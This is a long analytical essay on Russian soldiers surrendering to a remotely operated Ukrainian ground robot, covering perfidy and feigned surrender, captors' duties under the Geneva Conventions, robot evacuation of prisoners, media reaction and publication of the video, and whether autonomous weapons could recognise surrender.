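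Three words from a loudspeaker are too few to resolve the ambiguity, and the English version may be a loose translation. The 63rd Brigade's recorded message to a soldier that this was his last chance is similarly ambiguous, though in context it most likely meant the last chance before an attack. The 158th Brigade's threat to destroy a shelter in an hour was closer to an ordinary warning because it specified a target and a time. A safer message would be: "We will attack in ten minutes. Anyone who comes out with his hands up will live, even after the attack starts." This keeps pressure on the soldiers without suggesting that a late surrender is worthless.

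The operator's next action matters more than the wording. In the July 2025 operation, the men showed their cardboard sign as a robot full of explosives approached. Once the operators could read the sign and stop the robot, they had to stop it, whatever anyone had said over a loudspeaker beforehand.

### Feigned surrender and a hand moving towards a weapon

Article 37 of the Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means winning the enemy's trust by making him believe that the law protects someone, with intent to betray that trust. Feigning surrender is one of the treaty's examples. Camouflage, decoys and false information are lawful ruses because they don't exploit the enemy's respect for legal protection.

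Article 37 is hard to apply when only a robot is within reach. A soldier who raises his hands, walks up to a Droid and blows it up has deceived the operator, but he has not killed, injured or captured anyone, so read literally, Article 37 has not been violated. The ICRC's short definition of surrender doesn't make this distinction and describes feigning surrender as a forbidden act of perfidy. If he waits for the evacuation team and kills one of them, he has clearly violated Article 37. In both cases he has committed a hostile act and lost his protection.

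Operators can commit perfidy too, because the prohibition also covers making an enemy believe that he is entitled to protection in order to betray him. An operator would do this by promising to spare soldiers who followed a drone while intending to shoot them once they were in the open.

A shot from the house after one man has surrendered is not necessarily perfidy. During the Battle of Goose Green in 1982, a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward after some Argentine troops raised a white flag, and enemy fire killed all three. The shots may have come from a different group that didn't know about the flag. A robot's operator could face the same uncertainty if the first man out of a house had surrendered without telling the others.

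When some soldiers fake a surrender, surrendering becomes more dangerous for everyone after them. In 2003 Iraqis pretended to surrender in at least two ambushes and then killed US Marines. Afterwards, American troops were more likely to shoot Iraqis who behaved unexpectedly while surrendering. Sri Lanka's army chief said in 2001 that Tamil Tiger fighters used the trick so often that his soldiers shot them on sight, and few would risk taking a prisoner. Past deception can justify keeping a surrendering man at a distance and searching him carefully, but not refusing every surrender. A remote operator has even less excuse to refuse, because he risks losing only a machine.

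Soldiers face the hardest decision when a man who seems to have surrendered reaches for something. Jasutis and colleagues advise soldiers to keep their guns trained on surrendering enemies and to fire only if they see a hostile act or a clear sign of hostile intent, which can include a sudden movement towards a concealed weapon. Once the surrender is complete, they say, captors may use only the force needed to deal with the threat, and may use deadly force only as a last resort against an imminent deadly threat.

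If a Ukrainian evacuation team was already in the courtyard and a prisoner pulled out a grenade, the operator could shoot him. If only the robot was there, it is less certain that the operator could. De Preux's commentary counts destroying the captor's equipment as a hostile act, so under Article 41 the man would become a lawful target again. But he would not be threatening anyone's life, so the stricter standard would favour holding fire. The case for restraint is stronger if he is already a prisoner of war, because the Third Geneva Convention treats firing on prisoners as an extreme measure that must follow a warning.

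The operator has few other ways to respond, since a Droid can't grab a man's arm. He could back the robot away or fire a warning burst into the snow, and if he had a loudspeaker he could tell the man to keep still. Geneva Call recommends using uncrewed systems to give surrendering soldiers instructions where feasible. In its checklist, it also tells operators to cancel or suspend an attack if they doubt the target's status. That is more cautious than the law as Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte describe it, which doesn't require anyone to presume that an enemy has surrendered if he hasn't made it clear. The cautious approach suits a ground robot because a man unbuckling his vest can look ambiguous on a screen.

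Even if the operator is entitled to shoot one man, the other two keep their protection as long as they lie still. The three men were lying in the same yard, and the Droid's gun usually fires about 12 rounds a second, so a burst aimed at one could hit the others.

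## Moving, guarding and treating prisoners taken by a machine

Most of the work of taking the three soldiers prisoner remained after they lay down in the snow beside the robot. The Ukrainians still had to search them, tend to the man with blood on him, keep both armies from firing at them, take them to the rear and record their names. Nobody has published how they did any of this. A robot could have helped with each task, but people had to finish nearly all of them.

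### What Ukraine owed the three men

The Third Geneva Convention sets out the main duties toward prisoners of war. These duties begin when a soldier falls into the enemy's power, which may have happened while the three men were still alone with the robot. Article 12 makes Ukraine, as the captor, responsible for the prisoners' treatment, even if the operator and the evacuation team belong to different units.

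Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention requires humane treatment at all times. It covers omissions as well as acts, so leaving a prisoner to freeze in a courtyard could violate it even if nobody touched him. It also protects prisoners from violence, intimidation and public curiosity. The protection from public curiosity is relevant to the release of the video. Article 15 entitles prisoners to free medical care.

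Article 19 requires the captor to evacuate prisoners as soon as possible to a camp out of danger and not to expose them to unnecessary danger while they wait. The captor may temporarily keep back a wounded or sick prisoner if moving him would be riskier than leaving him where he is. Article 20 requires a humane evacuation, in conditions similar to those in which the captor's own troops move, with enough food, water, clothing and medical attention.

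None of these articles requires a human to carry the water or the prisoner. It is less clear how much they require of a captor who isn't there. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte asked in Articles of War whether Ukraine would have to airdrop shelter or supplies to Russians who had surrendered to a drone but couldn't reach a collection point for a long time, and left the question open. They thought Ukraine should do its best to comply, but that negligent failures would not be "grave breaches", the Convention's most serious category of violation.

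It is reasonable to expect an airdrop on this front. Olena Ivanenko, a Ukrainian medic, told AFP in August 2025 that her unit often sends food and medicine to stranded soldiers by aerial drone, according to The Standard's *How Ukrainian soldiers use robots to evacuate wounded colleagues*. A unit that does this for its own soldiers could hardly claim to be unable to do the same for prisoners, unless it had no drone to spare.

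### Searching and guarding

Jasutis and colleagues advise captors to restrain prisoners immediately, then search them for hidden weapons, equipment and useful documents. The Droid has no mechanical arms, so it can do neither. If its operator had a way to give the men instructions, he or she could have made a rough check by telling each one to open his coat, turn round and empty his pockets. Ordering them to undress further would have revealed more but might have endangered their health in the January snow. A proper search has to wait until people arrive. The robot can cover them with its gun as they approach, provided they stay out of its line of fire.

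An armed robot is better suited to guarding, but the prisoners may find it terrifying. Jasutis and colleagues warn captors not to blindfold or hood prisoners, who may think they are about to be executed and start fighting, or scream to others not to surrender. A machine gun pointed at them in silence could have a similar effect, which is a good reason to fit the robot with a loudspeaker.

Article 18 of the Convention allows captors to take weapons and military equipment but leaves prisoners their helmets, gas masks and "like articles issued for personal protection". The body armour in the snow fits that description, though few infantrymen wore body armour in 1949. A captor has good reason to have a vest taken off and checked for grenades, but should then give it back for the journey, because a prisoner faces the same shrapnel as a wounded soldier evacuated over similar ground. Soldiers of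 the Khartiia brigade left a wounded comrade's armour and helmet on and covered him with an "armor blanket" before a robot took him away, according to Militarnyi's *Khartiia ground drone evacuates wounded soldier 12 km from the front line*.

### The man with blood on him

The operator could presumably see the blood, but a camera can't show whose it was or whether the man had wounds under his clothes. A medic with the same video feed could have asked him questions over a loudspeaker, had him answer with gestures, and watched for changes in his condition.

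A medic can also direct treatment from a distance if somebody is there to carry it out. ArmyInform's *Rescue of Private "Spartak"* (2026) describes how a mine wounded a Ukrainian soldier in the legs and his comrades packed the wounds with the help of a remote consultation before a robot collected him. Forces News' *Less robot wars more robot rescues* describes how a surgeon used video to guide soldiers near Pokrovske, none of them doctors, as they gave a comrade blood dropped by a bomber drone. Vivdych's *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* (2026) reports that another man needed more than a litre of blood at his position before a robot could take him 14 kilometres to safer ground.

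Somebody had to press the dressing into the wound or put in the needle. Unless Ukrainian soldiers were close by, the other two prisoners were the only people in the courtyard who could have done it. The operator could have let one of them help, but that meant letting a man nobody had searched get up and open a pouch. While only a robot was within reach, the risk was worth taking for a man who needed treatment. A drone could also have dropped a dressing, so nobody had to open a pouch, though the operator would have needed to warn the men what was falling.

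Treatment therefore needs people, but they don't have to be the captor's own soldiers. If the man had been too badly hurt to move safely, Article 19 would have allowed the Ukrainians to leave him in the danger zone temporarily, but they would still have owed him medical care there.

### Keeping Ukrainian units from attacking

To keep other Ukrainian units from attacking the prisoners, the operator has to report their number, location and route, and a command post has to pass this on to every crew and artillery unit that might fire. The robot can supply the location and images, but people have to relay the warning. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte raised the same problem for prisoners who must take a roundabout route to Ukrainian lines. The problem gets harder when the route crosses several units' sectors.

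A white cloth tied to each man's arm would help a Ukrainian pilot who had missed the message see that the men had surrendered. It would also identify them to Russian pilots.

Prisoners also need cover from Russian fire. According to an ICRC commentary quoted by Jasutis and colleagues, captors expose prisoners to danger unnecessarily if the prisoners come under enemy fire when the captors could have sheltered them. The house was the nearest shelter to the courtyard, but nobody is known to have searched it, and the men might have left rifles inside. A ditch or an empty shed would have been better, if there was one within view of a camera.

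Staying beside the robot was itself dangerous. In Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, Maksym Shtrul, who commands a Ukrainian medical company, described about 15 Russian FPV drones and artillery attacking a single robot during an evacuation. He thought the Russians tried to hit anything that moved rather than systematically hunting ground robots.

### Attacks by the prisoners' own side

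Ukraine has also accused Russian drone operators of killing Russians who were surrendering. On 20 October 2025 its Southern Defence Forces reported that a Russian drone had dropped an explosive on a soldier who was giving himself up on the Orikhiv front, in Zaporizhzhia region, killing him instantly. *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) includes a still from the video they released. ArmyInform reported that two of the four men survived the January 2026 attack on soldiers surrendering to the Rubizh brigade, and that the battalion published footage of the surrender and part of a conversation with the prisoners.

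Footage like this is good evidence that an explosion hit people who were surrendering, but weaker evidence of who flew the drone and what the pilot was thinking. Both videos came from Ukrainian units, and viewers can rarely tell which army a small drone belongs to. A Russian pilot might have mistaken four men walking in the open for Ukrainian infantry, though a pilot who drops a charge on one man usually has time to look at him first. The chief of staff of the Third Army Corps later described Russian forces trying to kill their own men as they gave up. The Ukrainian accounts are probably right about who attacked, but the Southern Defence Forces' explanation, that the Russians wanted to hide signs of disobedience, is an interpretation.

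Russian media made similar accusations against Ukraine in the summer of 2026, with much less evidence. On 3 July the Russian news site Lenta.ru repeated a report by the state agency RIA Novosti that a Ukrainian drone had attacked three Ukrainian soldiers as they surrendered near Rovnoye, in Zaporizhzhia region. The only source was a Russian soldier, call sign "Dava", who said that the drone "flew into" its own side's men and that they were about 30 to 40 years old. Lenta.ru's headline said the men had been killed, but the article said only that the drone had attacked them. It did not give the men's names, their unit or the date of the attack, and it used a Reuters photograph without stating any connection to the event.

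The same article recalled an accusation from June that foreign fighters on the Ukrainian side had surrendered in the same region, that Russian soldiers had led them out of an area watched by Ukrainian drones, and that Ukrainian forces had then tracked them down and struck them several times. Lenta.ru's summary didn't say how many victims there were and included no footage. Both Russian claims could be true, but a single soldier's word, passed on by a state agency, is not enough to establish the July attack, and the June summary named no witness.

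Ukraine must protect its prisoners no matter who attacks them. Article 13 of the Convention requires protection against violence, Article 20 requires all suitable precautions during evacuation, and neither makes an exception for violence from the prisoners' own army. In practice, this means choosing a covered route and waiting until fewer drones are overhead. Some evacuation robots carry jammers, but these may also cut the link to a Ukrainian drone guiding the prisoners.

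### Carrying prisoners to the rear

Two Ukrainian accounts from early 2026 describe Russian prisoners who rode to the rear on ground robots. In one, reported on 5 January, fighters from Alpha, the special operations centre of the Security Service of Ukraine, used a DevDroid TW 12.7 to carry a prisoner from the front to other fighters from the service. Ukrainska Pravda gave its source as DevDroid, which had an interest in the story. The published account doesn't give the date, place or distance of the transfer, or the man's condition.

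The other case was in the Lyman sector, where the courtyard capture probably took place a few weeks earlier. Soldiers of the 115th Separate Mechanised Brigade had captured a Russian and asked the 20th Separate Drone Systems Brigade, known as K-2, to bring him out by robot. An officer with the call sign "Ram" said on 19 February that K-2 had returned the prisoner to the 115th for interrogation, according to ArmyInform's *The Prisoner Even Thanks Us*. Ram also said the prisoner had thanked both brigades, though Ram had not spoken to him.

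Soldiers had apparently captured both men before a robot carried them, so someone was there to search them and help them on board. Neither case shows a robot collecting a prisoner whom no soldier had reached.

Robots carry many more wounded Ukrainians than prisoners. Kohanets reports in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers* that the corps, which fights on the Lyman front, carried out more than 18,000 robot missions in its first year and evacuated more than 600 wounded soldiers by robot. This helps a captor comply with Article 20 of the Third Geneva Convention, because a prisoner on a robot travels much as the captor's own wounded do.

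The journey is slow and rough. At top speed, the Droid's base vehicle could cover 14 kilometres in two hours, but the rescue of "Spartak" took more than five. In Ukrinform's *Evacuation Under Fire*, Serhii Pavlyshyn, a battalion commander in the 57th Brigade, said a single evacuation takes 15 to 20 hours without preparation. Shtrul said craters, fallen trees and rivers can block the route, and a medic can do little for the passenger on the way. The head of Khartiia's ground-robot department called such evacuations "a last resort". For prisoners who can walk, following an aerial drone may be faster and no more dangerous. It may also be the only practical way to move three men at once.

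An armed robot is poorly suited to carrying wounded prisoners. UNITED24 Media's *Wounded Ukrainian soldier survives FPV strike thanks to armored evacuation bot* describes a man who escaped further injury because he was inside an armoured capsule, though soldiers from a neighbouring unit still had to pull him out. DevDroid's published descriptions of the TW 12.7 mention a gun turret but no capsule. If the operator fired the gun on the way, the prisoner would be riding on a target. Article 23 of the Convention forbids sending prisoners into areas where they may be exposed to the fire of the combat zone. A captor has to cross such an area to get them out, but that does not justify fighting from the vehicle that carries them.

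Restraining prisoners, as is usually advised, can also be dangerous on a robot. When a Ukrainian evacuation robot hit a mine, its operator watched the wounded passenger crawl away from the smoke, and his team sent another robot, The Standard reported. A prisoner with his hands and feet tied might not have been able to crawl away. But an untied prisoner could jump off or damage the controls, with no guard on board to stop him. Ukrainska Pravda (2025) listed panic as a risk even with a wounded Ukrainian passenger. The robot that carried "Spartak" had an audio link inside its capsule, which would let an operator calm a frightened prisoner and warn him to stay put. Tying only the prisoner's hands, in front of his body, may be a reasonable compromise after a thorough search.

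### When the captor must let prisoners go

Article 41(3) of Additional Protocol I requires a captor who cannot evacuate a prisoner to release him with all feasible precautions for his safety, but only if the cause is "unusual conditions of combat".

A prisoner whom only a robot can reach might qualify for release under the 1977 Protocol, but one difficulty is that the rule covers only "unusual" conditions of combat. AFP reported in 2025 that drones made any movement potentially fatal up to 10 kilometres behind the front on the Ukrainian side. That danger would have been extraordinary when states adopted the Protocol, but it is now routine in Ukraine. If it were enough to require release, Ukraine might have to free most of the Russians it captures near the front, even while it continued to evacuate its own wounded.

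It matters more whether the conditions prevent evacuation or only delay it. The ICRC commentary quoted by Jasutis and colleagues accepts a short delay because fighting units often lack the means to take prisoners to the rear themselves. Waiting until dark, or for a robot that needs 15 hours, would usually count as delay. A drone can guide out a man who can walk. Article 41(3) is therefore relevant mainly when a prisoner can't walk, no team can reach him, and the robots sent for him have failed or have no passable route. It could also apply if the Ukrainians were about to lose the area.

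Article 20 compares the evacuation of prisoners with the movement of the captor's own troops, which suggests a practical test. If a unit would send a robot to the same courtyard for a wounded Ukrainian, it should not call the evacuation of a wounded Russian impossible. Robots often fail to arrive, so the evacuation might not succeed, but the unit can still attempt it.

A captor who can no longer guard prisoners may not shoot them. Jasutis and colleagues imagine a platoon that has sent 60 prisoners to a building 500 metres away with four guards. When fighting breaks out, the commander calls the guards back. They must go, and they may not harm the prisoners, even though the prisoners could rejoin their own army. They also may not bring the prisoners into the trenches, where they would be in danger. Likewise, an operator who needed his robot elsewhere would be allowed to drive it away, but not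 to kill the three soldiers to stop them from fighting again.

To release the men safely, the operator would have to make clear that they were free to go and warn them of any mines he knew about. His unit could drop water and dressings, let them keep their body armour and ask nearby crews not to attack them while they left. A released soldier who took up a rifle again would become a lawful target.

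A prisoner may dread release if he fears that his own side's drones will attack him. Simply sending him back the way he came would then be of little use as a precaution. Article 41(3) doesn't stop him from surrendering again, so the operator could point him towards Ukrainian lines or a cellar where a team might collect him later.

### Recording who the prisoners are

Under Article 20 of the Convention, the captor must draw up, as soon as possible, a list of the prisoners it evacuates. When questioned, a prisoner has to give only his surname and first names, rank, date of birth and service number or equivalent details. The captor must question him in a language he understands and may not use any form of coercion to get more. If a prisoner is too badly hurt to identify himself, the captor must hand him over to the medical service.

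A robot's operator could begin recording the prisoners' details. The camera records how many men surrendered, when and in what condition. With a microphone on the robot, the operator could also ask their names, but he should not aim a machine gun at a man to make him answer. A prisoner could also hold his identity card up to the lens. At 5 metres, a camera with a 5-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide would show a 10-centimetre card about 440 pixels wide, enough to read large print if the camera could focus that close.

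People have to carry out the remaining steps. American Marines learn to tag each prisoner after the search. Under the Convention, a prisoner keeps his identity card, badges and personal belongings. Captors may take his money only on an officer's order and after recording the amount, and they must give him an itemised receipt. A provisional list made through the camera before any of this would be useful, because a prisoner may pass through two or three units before he reaches a camp, as the man in the Lyman case did.

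## The release of the video and the reactions to it

The video of the three soldiers, whose names never became public, went viral on the morning of 27 January 2026, dev.ua reported. It wrote that the robot "turned out to be" a DevDroid product, which suggests that people were sharing the video before the company identified its machine. But dev.ua's headline called it a video from the developers, and Euromaidan Press wrote the next day that DevDroid had released it.

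DevDroid is the earliest publisher of the video anyone has named, but nobody has identified the first account to post it. Soldiers operated the robot, so the company presumably got the recording from them. The unit may have posted it first, or a soldier may have sent it to friends, one of whom put it online. Fedoryshyn's surprise at reports of the surrender is consistent with DevDroid hearing the news from others, but the unit could have told the company privately before anything appeared.

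### How the story spread

On 28 January Tymofiy Mylovanov, an economist and former Ukrainian economy minister, posted the video on X and credited the news site Militarnyi. Tangermann embedded the post in his Futurism article. The Indian magazine The Week and Hambling in Forbes covered the capture on 29 January.

DevDroid had written that there was no risk to Ukrainian fighters, but Mylovanov wrote "Zero Ukrainian casualties", which is a different claim because soldiers can come through a dangerous operation unhurt. He also wrote that Ukraine had "forced" the men to surrender, which is unconfirmed. Fewer outlets repeated the line about the exchange fund. Litnarovych quoted it, but dev.ua and Euromaidan Press quoted only other parts of the statement.

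Militarnyi's *UGV Eliminates Russian Infantry During Ambush Near Pokrovsk* later gave 27 January as the date of the capture. If so, the Ukrainian soldiers would have had to take the prisoners and get the footage online in time for it to go viral the same morning. Militarnyi more likely used the date the footage was published.

Another account may describe a different event. 112.ua's *How a Ukrainian Robot Drone Captured Three Russian Soldiers*, an undated summary of a report by the Ukrainian news outlet TSN, places the capture on the Zaporizhzhia front and quotes an expert who identified the robot as a Droid 12.7. Fedoryshyn told Business Insider that Russians had surrendered to DevDroid's robots on other occasions, so there could have been a second group of three. Alternatively, TSN or 112.ua may have mixed up the details of the January capture.

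### What the publishers stood to gain

DevDroid was selling ground robots in a fast-growing market. According to a study cited by the Milwaukee Independent, Ukraine's ground-robot market grew by 488 per cent in 2025. An official at Brave1, the government's defence innovation platform, said Ukraine would contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025. Brigades also buy robots directly, so a video that impressed soldiers could help attract customers. About 40 Ukrainian manufacturers were competing for this business, according to figures Hambling cited from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank.

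The company used other operations in the same way. On 5 January it had publicised the evacuation of a Russian prisoner on one of its robots, and Ukrainska Pravda's account also mentioned the stock of prisoners for exchange. Militarnyi reported that after the battle in March, chief executive Yurii Poritskyi said each such mission meant "a real reduction in risks for personnel", which may be true but also helps the company sell its robots.

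The army could hope that the video would improve morale and attract recruits. A man deciding whether to enlist might find "People safe" more persuasive than a patriotic appeal, especially if he thinks he could become an operator. But no published evidence shows that the video brought in recruits. Units also compete for prestige. *Are Robots Replacing Soldiers in Ukraine War?*, a Kyiv Post article (Zakharchenko, 2026), quotes an operator from the Khartiia brigade, call sign "Gurni", who described "a bit of friendly competition" over who could be first to make a new method work.

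The Ukrainian state wants Russian soldiers to see that they can surrender and live. Charter 97 reported that Fedorov announced on X in March that Ukraine was filming surrenders to drones. According to the "I Want to Live" website, several thousand servicemen have already saved their lives by surrendering. The January video partly supports that message, since three men walk up to a machine gun and nobody reported that it fired. But none of the descriptions mentions anyone bandaging the man with blood on him or giving the three water. DevDroid's statement refers to "our fighters" and the exchange fund, so it seems to be meant for Ukrainians. A frightened Russian soldier would learn more from a later interview with one of the prisoners, with his face hidden.

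Footage published on 8 January may also have weakened any encouragement the robot video gave Russian soldiers to surrender. It showed a Russian drone striking men who were surrendering, which gave soldiers reason to fear their own side but also to stay under cover rather than give themselves up.

### Reactions in Russia

No Russian official, state news outlet or military blogger is known to have reacted to the video, and the Ukrainian and Western articles about the capture don't quote any such reaction. This is weak evidence that they stayed silent, because a blogger could have mocked or dismissed the video on Telegram without any foreign journalist noticing.

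It would make sense for Russian officials to stay silent. According to *A Ukrainian arms maker was surprised to see Russian soldiers surrender*, Ukraine alleges that some Russian commanders tell their troops not to surrender. A denial would have drawn more attention to men who did. Russian media do report surrenders by Ukrainians, as RIA Novosti did that summer in its stories about surrenders to Russian drones. Russian bloggers also discussed the supply failures behind the mass captures in the autumn, but they may have considered the surrender of three men less important.

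### A turning point or a supporting role

Many outlets treated the capture as part of a historic change. India's The Week wrote that armed robots were "revolutionising the battlefield", and Euromaidan Press presented the capture as a milestone, partly because it believed the robot was autonomous. Tangermann thought such machines had given Ukraine a considerable tactical edge. By April, The Independent's *Ukraine’s land robots are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia* (2026) described ground robots as "assuming command over the battlefield".

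Hambling argued that armed robots are less new than an army that can afford to lose many of them. The US Army tested a robot with machine guns, the Prowler, in 1985, and sent another, SWORDS, to Iraq in 2008, but never used it in combat. It cancelled its latest programme in the summer of 2025, apparently over cost, and an official complained of paying almost $3 million per vehicle. A Droid costs about a hundredth of that.

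The Lowy Institute wrote that ground robots were moving into attack roles. It described machines with turrets that drive up to a Russian dugout, open fire and withdraw, and noted that footage of robots killing Russian soldiers was becoming common. In January the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade also released a video of a robot with 12 anti-tank mines attacking Russians inside a building. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the brigade's corps, which is known for its robots, forecast that units making full use of ground robots could need up to 30 per cent fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 per cent fewer.

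The Lowy Institute listed the January surrender among the signs of change and called it probably the first recorded surrender to a ground robot, overlooking the one in July 2025. But it wrote that robots were not replacing infantry, because soldiers still had to clear trenches and buildings and hold ground.

RAND's April 2026 commentary was about Zelensky's announcement of a captured position, but its argument also applies to the January video. Infantry can climb, jump and wade, while most ground robots depend on wheels or tracks. A self-driving robot would not need a constant control link, but it would need a great deal of computing power. Putting the computer on the robot makes it more expensive and complex, and putting it elsewhere means relying on a vulnerable link again. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026) likewise named communications and navigation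 as the obstacles to robot assaults.

RAND argued that these problems matter less when a robot carries supplies or lays mines, because it is cheaper, smaller and harder to spot than a crewed vehicle. Remote control doesn't greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, but the operator survives if the robot is destroyed. This is compatible with Biletskyi's forecast, because an army can have fewer infantry at the front without being smaller overall. 112.ua reported that former assault troops were retraining as operators.

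Gurni's figures support RAND's view. He told Zakharchenko that his battalion had completed more than 80 missions in about 20 days and delivered over 25 tonnes of supplies, or roughly 300 kilograms per trip. It had also evacuated more than 15 wounded soldiers. Armed missions were more limited. "Where there is no infantry, it is not yet our territory," he said. He is credible on the limits of robots because his brigade has carried out a robot assault and could gain by exaggerating what they can do.

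The reporting reached a wider audience through the British magazine The Week, which ran an article titled *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield*. The article quoted Kyiv Post's point that most of the robots' work remained logistical, though the headline suggested the opposite.

The Lowy Institute and RAND disagree less than their different emphases suggest. The Lowy Institute described the most ambitious things robots were doing, while RAND and Gurni described what robots mostly did and why. RAND's view that robots are not replacing infantry is more convincing than the more excited headlines, and the Lowy Institute shares it. The courtyard was also an unusually easy test, because the enemy came out to the robot and it didn't have to enter the house, climb stairs or search rooms. If the three men had stayed inside, the Ukrainians would have had to destroy the house, wait or send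 in soldiers.

Charter 97 quotes Luba Shipovich, who heads the Dignitas Ukraine foundation, as saying that it was wrong to think robots would completely replace infantry, "but this is our strategic goal".

### The rule on public curiosity

Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention requires captors to protect prisoners "against insults and public curiosity". The phrase dates from a 1929 convention, whose drafters had in mind captors who marched prisoners through jeering crowds. During the Second World War the German general Kurt Maelzer paraded Allied prisoners through Rome, and a court later convicted him for it. *Captured in the News* (VanLandingham, 2023) says the conviction rested on the parade itself, not on the photographs published afterwards.

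The Red Cross applies the rule to images as well. Mahnad (2022), an ICRC legal adviser, writes in *Shielding prisoners of war from public curiosity* that anything that allows the public to identify a prisoner presumably violates it, even without insult or ill intent. A captor may make an exception if the prisoner is a senior officer or wanted, or if publication serves the prisoner's vital interests, for example because he is missing. Humiliating images may be published only if there is a compelling public interest, such as exposing a serious violation of the law, and if they don't reveal who the prisoner is. The prisoner's consent makes no difference, because he depends entirely on his captor and the Convention doesn't let him renounce his rights.

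The UK government's *'Public curiosity' in the 1949 Geneva Conventions* (2007), written with the British Red Cross, takes almost the same position. VanLandingham, a law professor and retired US Air Force officer, disagrees that this position is binding law. In her view, a captor may publish images of recognisable prisoners as long as the images are not humiliating. She argues that the ICRC's interpretations don't bind states, that newspapers printed photographs of prisoners for most of the twentieth century with little protest, and that armies will disregard a rule that is too strict. The US military manual prohibits displaying prisoners "in a humiliating fashion" on television or the internet.

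She reads the British text as policy advice because otherwise its exceptions would permit breaking the law in the public interest. This is her weakest argument, since many legal rules contain exceptions. Her account of past practice also includes evidence against her view. President Clinton and the British foreign secretary protested when captors showed American soldiers on television during the 1999 Kosovo war. But states have never agreed on which images of prisoners are allowed, and she is right that Article 13 doesn't specify this.

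### Applying the rule to the January video

The men may not yet have been prisoners of war during part of the recording, but they almost certainly were when it appeared online, and publication exposed them to the public. The Convention binds Ukraine, not DevDroid, but Ukraine's duty would still apply if a Ukrainian unit gave the company the footage to publish.

Published descriptions of the video don't mention blurring or how clearly the men's faces can be seen. The men walked towards a camera near the ground, a good angle for recognising someone. On the ICRC's reading, Ukraine should have had the faces blurred if a relative or a former comrade could recognise them. Blurring would have done DevDroid almost no harm, since its robot would have looked just as impressive.

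The wounded soldier's blood strengthens the case for blurring the footage, because he had no say in whether strangers saw him injured and frightened. VanLandingham's test might still allow it, since a wounded man with his hands up is not necessarily humiliated. Tangermann wrote that the blood added to "the sense of surreal darkness", a reaction close to the ordinary meaning of "curiosity".

VanLandingham defends Ukraine's use of prisoners' images because the country is fighting a war of survival and foreign support depends partly on public opinion. This defence is much weaker for a manufacturer advertising a product. Under the ICRC's reading, neither winning foreign support nor advertising would justify showing a recognisable face.

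The remark beneath the video that the exchange fund had been "replenished" is callous, because it describes three people as stock. The phrase is routine in Ukraine, where troops celebrated every capture because it could help bring a Ukrainian prisoner home, according to Euromaidan Press. Exchanges also bring Russian prisoners home. The remark isn't clearly an insult in the legal sense, and it probably isn't a separate violation of Article 13.

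It also implies that the men would go back to Russia. Amnesty International (2022) warned that public appearances can endanger prisoners after their return and cause problems for their families during their captivity. A soldier whose face appears in a famous surrender video would struggle to convince his commanders that he was captured while unconscious.

In March 2022 Human Rights Watch (2022) had urged Ukraine to stop posting videos that exposed captured Russians to public curiosity, and in April it applied the same rule to Russia. It also welcomed the decision by Twitter, now called X, to remove posts by state-affiliated media accounts that showed prisoners from the war. As announced, that policy would not have covered a post by a private individual such as Mylovanov.

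There are serious arguments for publishing such videos. Euromaidan Press' *No, Ukraine’s videos of Russian POWs do not contravene the Geneva Convention* (2022) argued that they tell relatives what has happened to a prisoner and help to identify war criminals. VanLandingham notes that some American prisoners in Vietnam looked straight at the cameras, hoping that people at home would recognise them. Mahnad replies that the Convention already provides ways to inform families, through official information bureaus, the ICRC's tracing agency and cards that prisoners send home. These channels protect prisoners' privacy, but they help families only if the captor uses them.

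The defence in Euromaidan Press said that Ukraine revealed prisoners' identities only with their consent or to identify men guilty of war crimes. The January video doesn't appear to meet either condition, because nobody has accused the three men of a crime or reported that they agreed to appear.

Footage can also be evidence of how the operator treated the surrender, but investigators can use it without it being posted on social media. It does have to be published to show Russians that surrender is safe. Blurring the men's faces might make the video less convincing to a suspicious soldier, who could wonder whether they were actors, but it can still show him that they lived, which is what he needs to know.

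## Whether a robot could recognise surrender without an operator

In January, an operator watching a screen could see three men raise their hands and choose not to fire. If the radio link had failed at that moment, the Droid could not have fired, because its gun needs an operator's command. An autonomous weapon would keep selecting targets with nobody watching, so the men's lives would depend on whether its software recognised that they were surrendering.

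### What the software would have to work out

Posture is the simplest part of a surrender to recognise. The software has to find a person in the picture, locate his arms and hands, and classify the pose. The Droid's software can already find and follow people, but software can track a man without detecting whether he is aiming a rifle or holding up his hands.

Intent is harder to recognise, because similar poses can have different meanings. A soldier may also raise his arms to climb over a wall or throw something at a drone. And some soldiers surrender without raising their hands. The two men in July 2025 held out a cardboard sign, and a man with a broken arm may only be able to nod. To tell these cases apart, the software would have to use information about what happened before the gesture, where the man's weapon went and how he responded to any order.

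The software would also have to detect when a soldier changes his mind. A soldier who was shooting a minute ago may now be giving up, so the software must quickly drop an earlier "hostile" label. A soldier who has surrendered may get up again to attack, or only to run from a Russian drone. With several men in view, the software must also keep track of which is which. If two of the men in the courtyard had crossed paths and the software had confused them, it could have treated the one who had surrendered as the one still at the door.

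A camera can't see a grenade under a coat, so a fake surrender may show no sign that software could detect. A robot with no friendly troops nearby could wait. If an evacuation team was close by, waiting could get people killed, and the software would have to judge whether a moving hand was a threat.

### Sparrow's argument from perception and context

Sparrow (2015), a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, gives the fullest argument that recognising surrender will be difficult for machines, in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*. He grants that some autonomous weapons can tell military targets from civilian ones, and he sees no reason in principle why a machine could never recognise surrender, since people can. But he expected the task to remain hard for perhaps several decades.

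One reason was that surrender is hard to perceive. Sparrow suggested that a weapon might identify enemy soldiers by looking for a heat signature the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Detecting that the same soldier has dropped his weapon, left cover and put up his hands is much harder. A rule that works for finding soldiers can still fail when they surrender, because a man who has just laid his rifle at his feet still has a firearm within half a metre.

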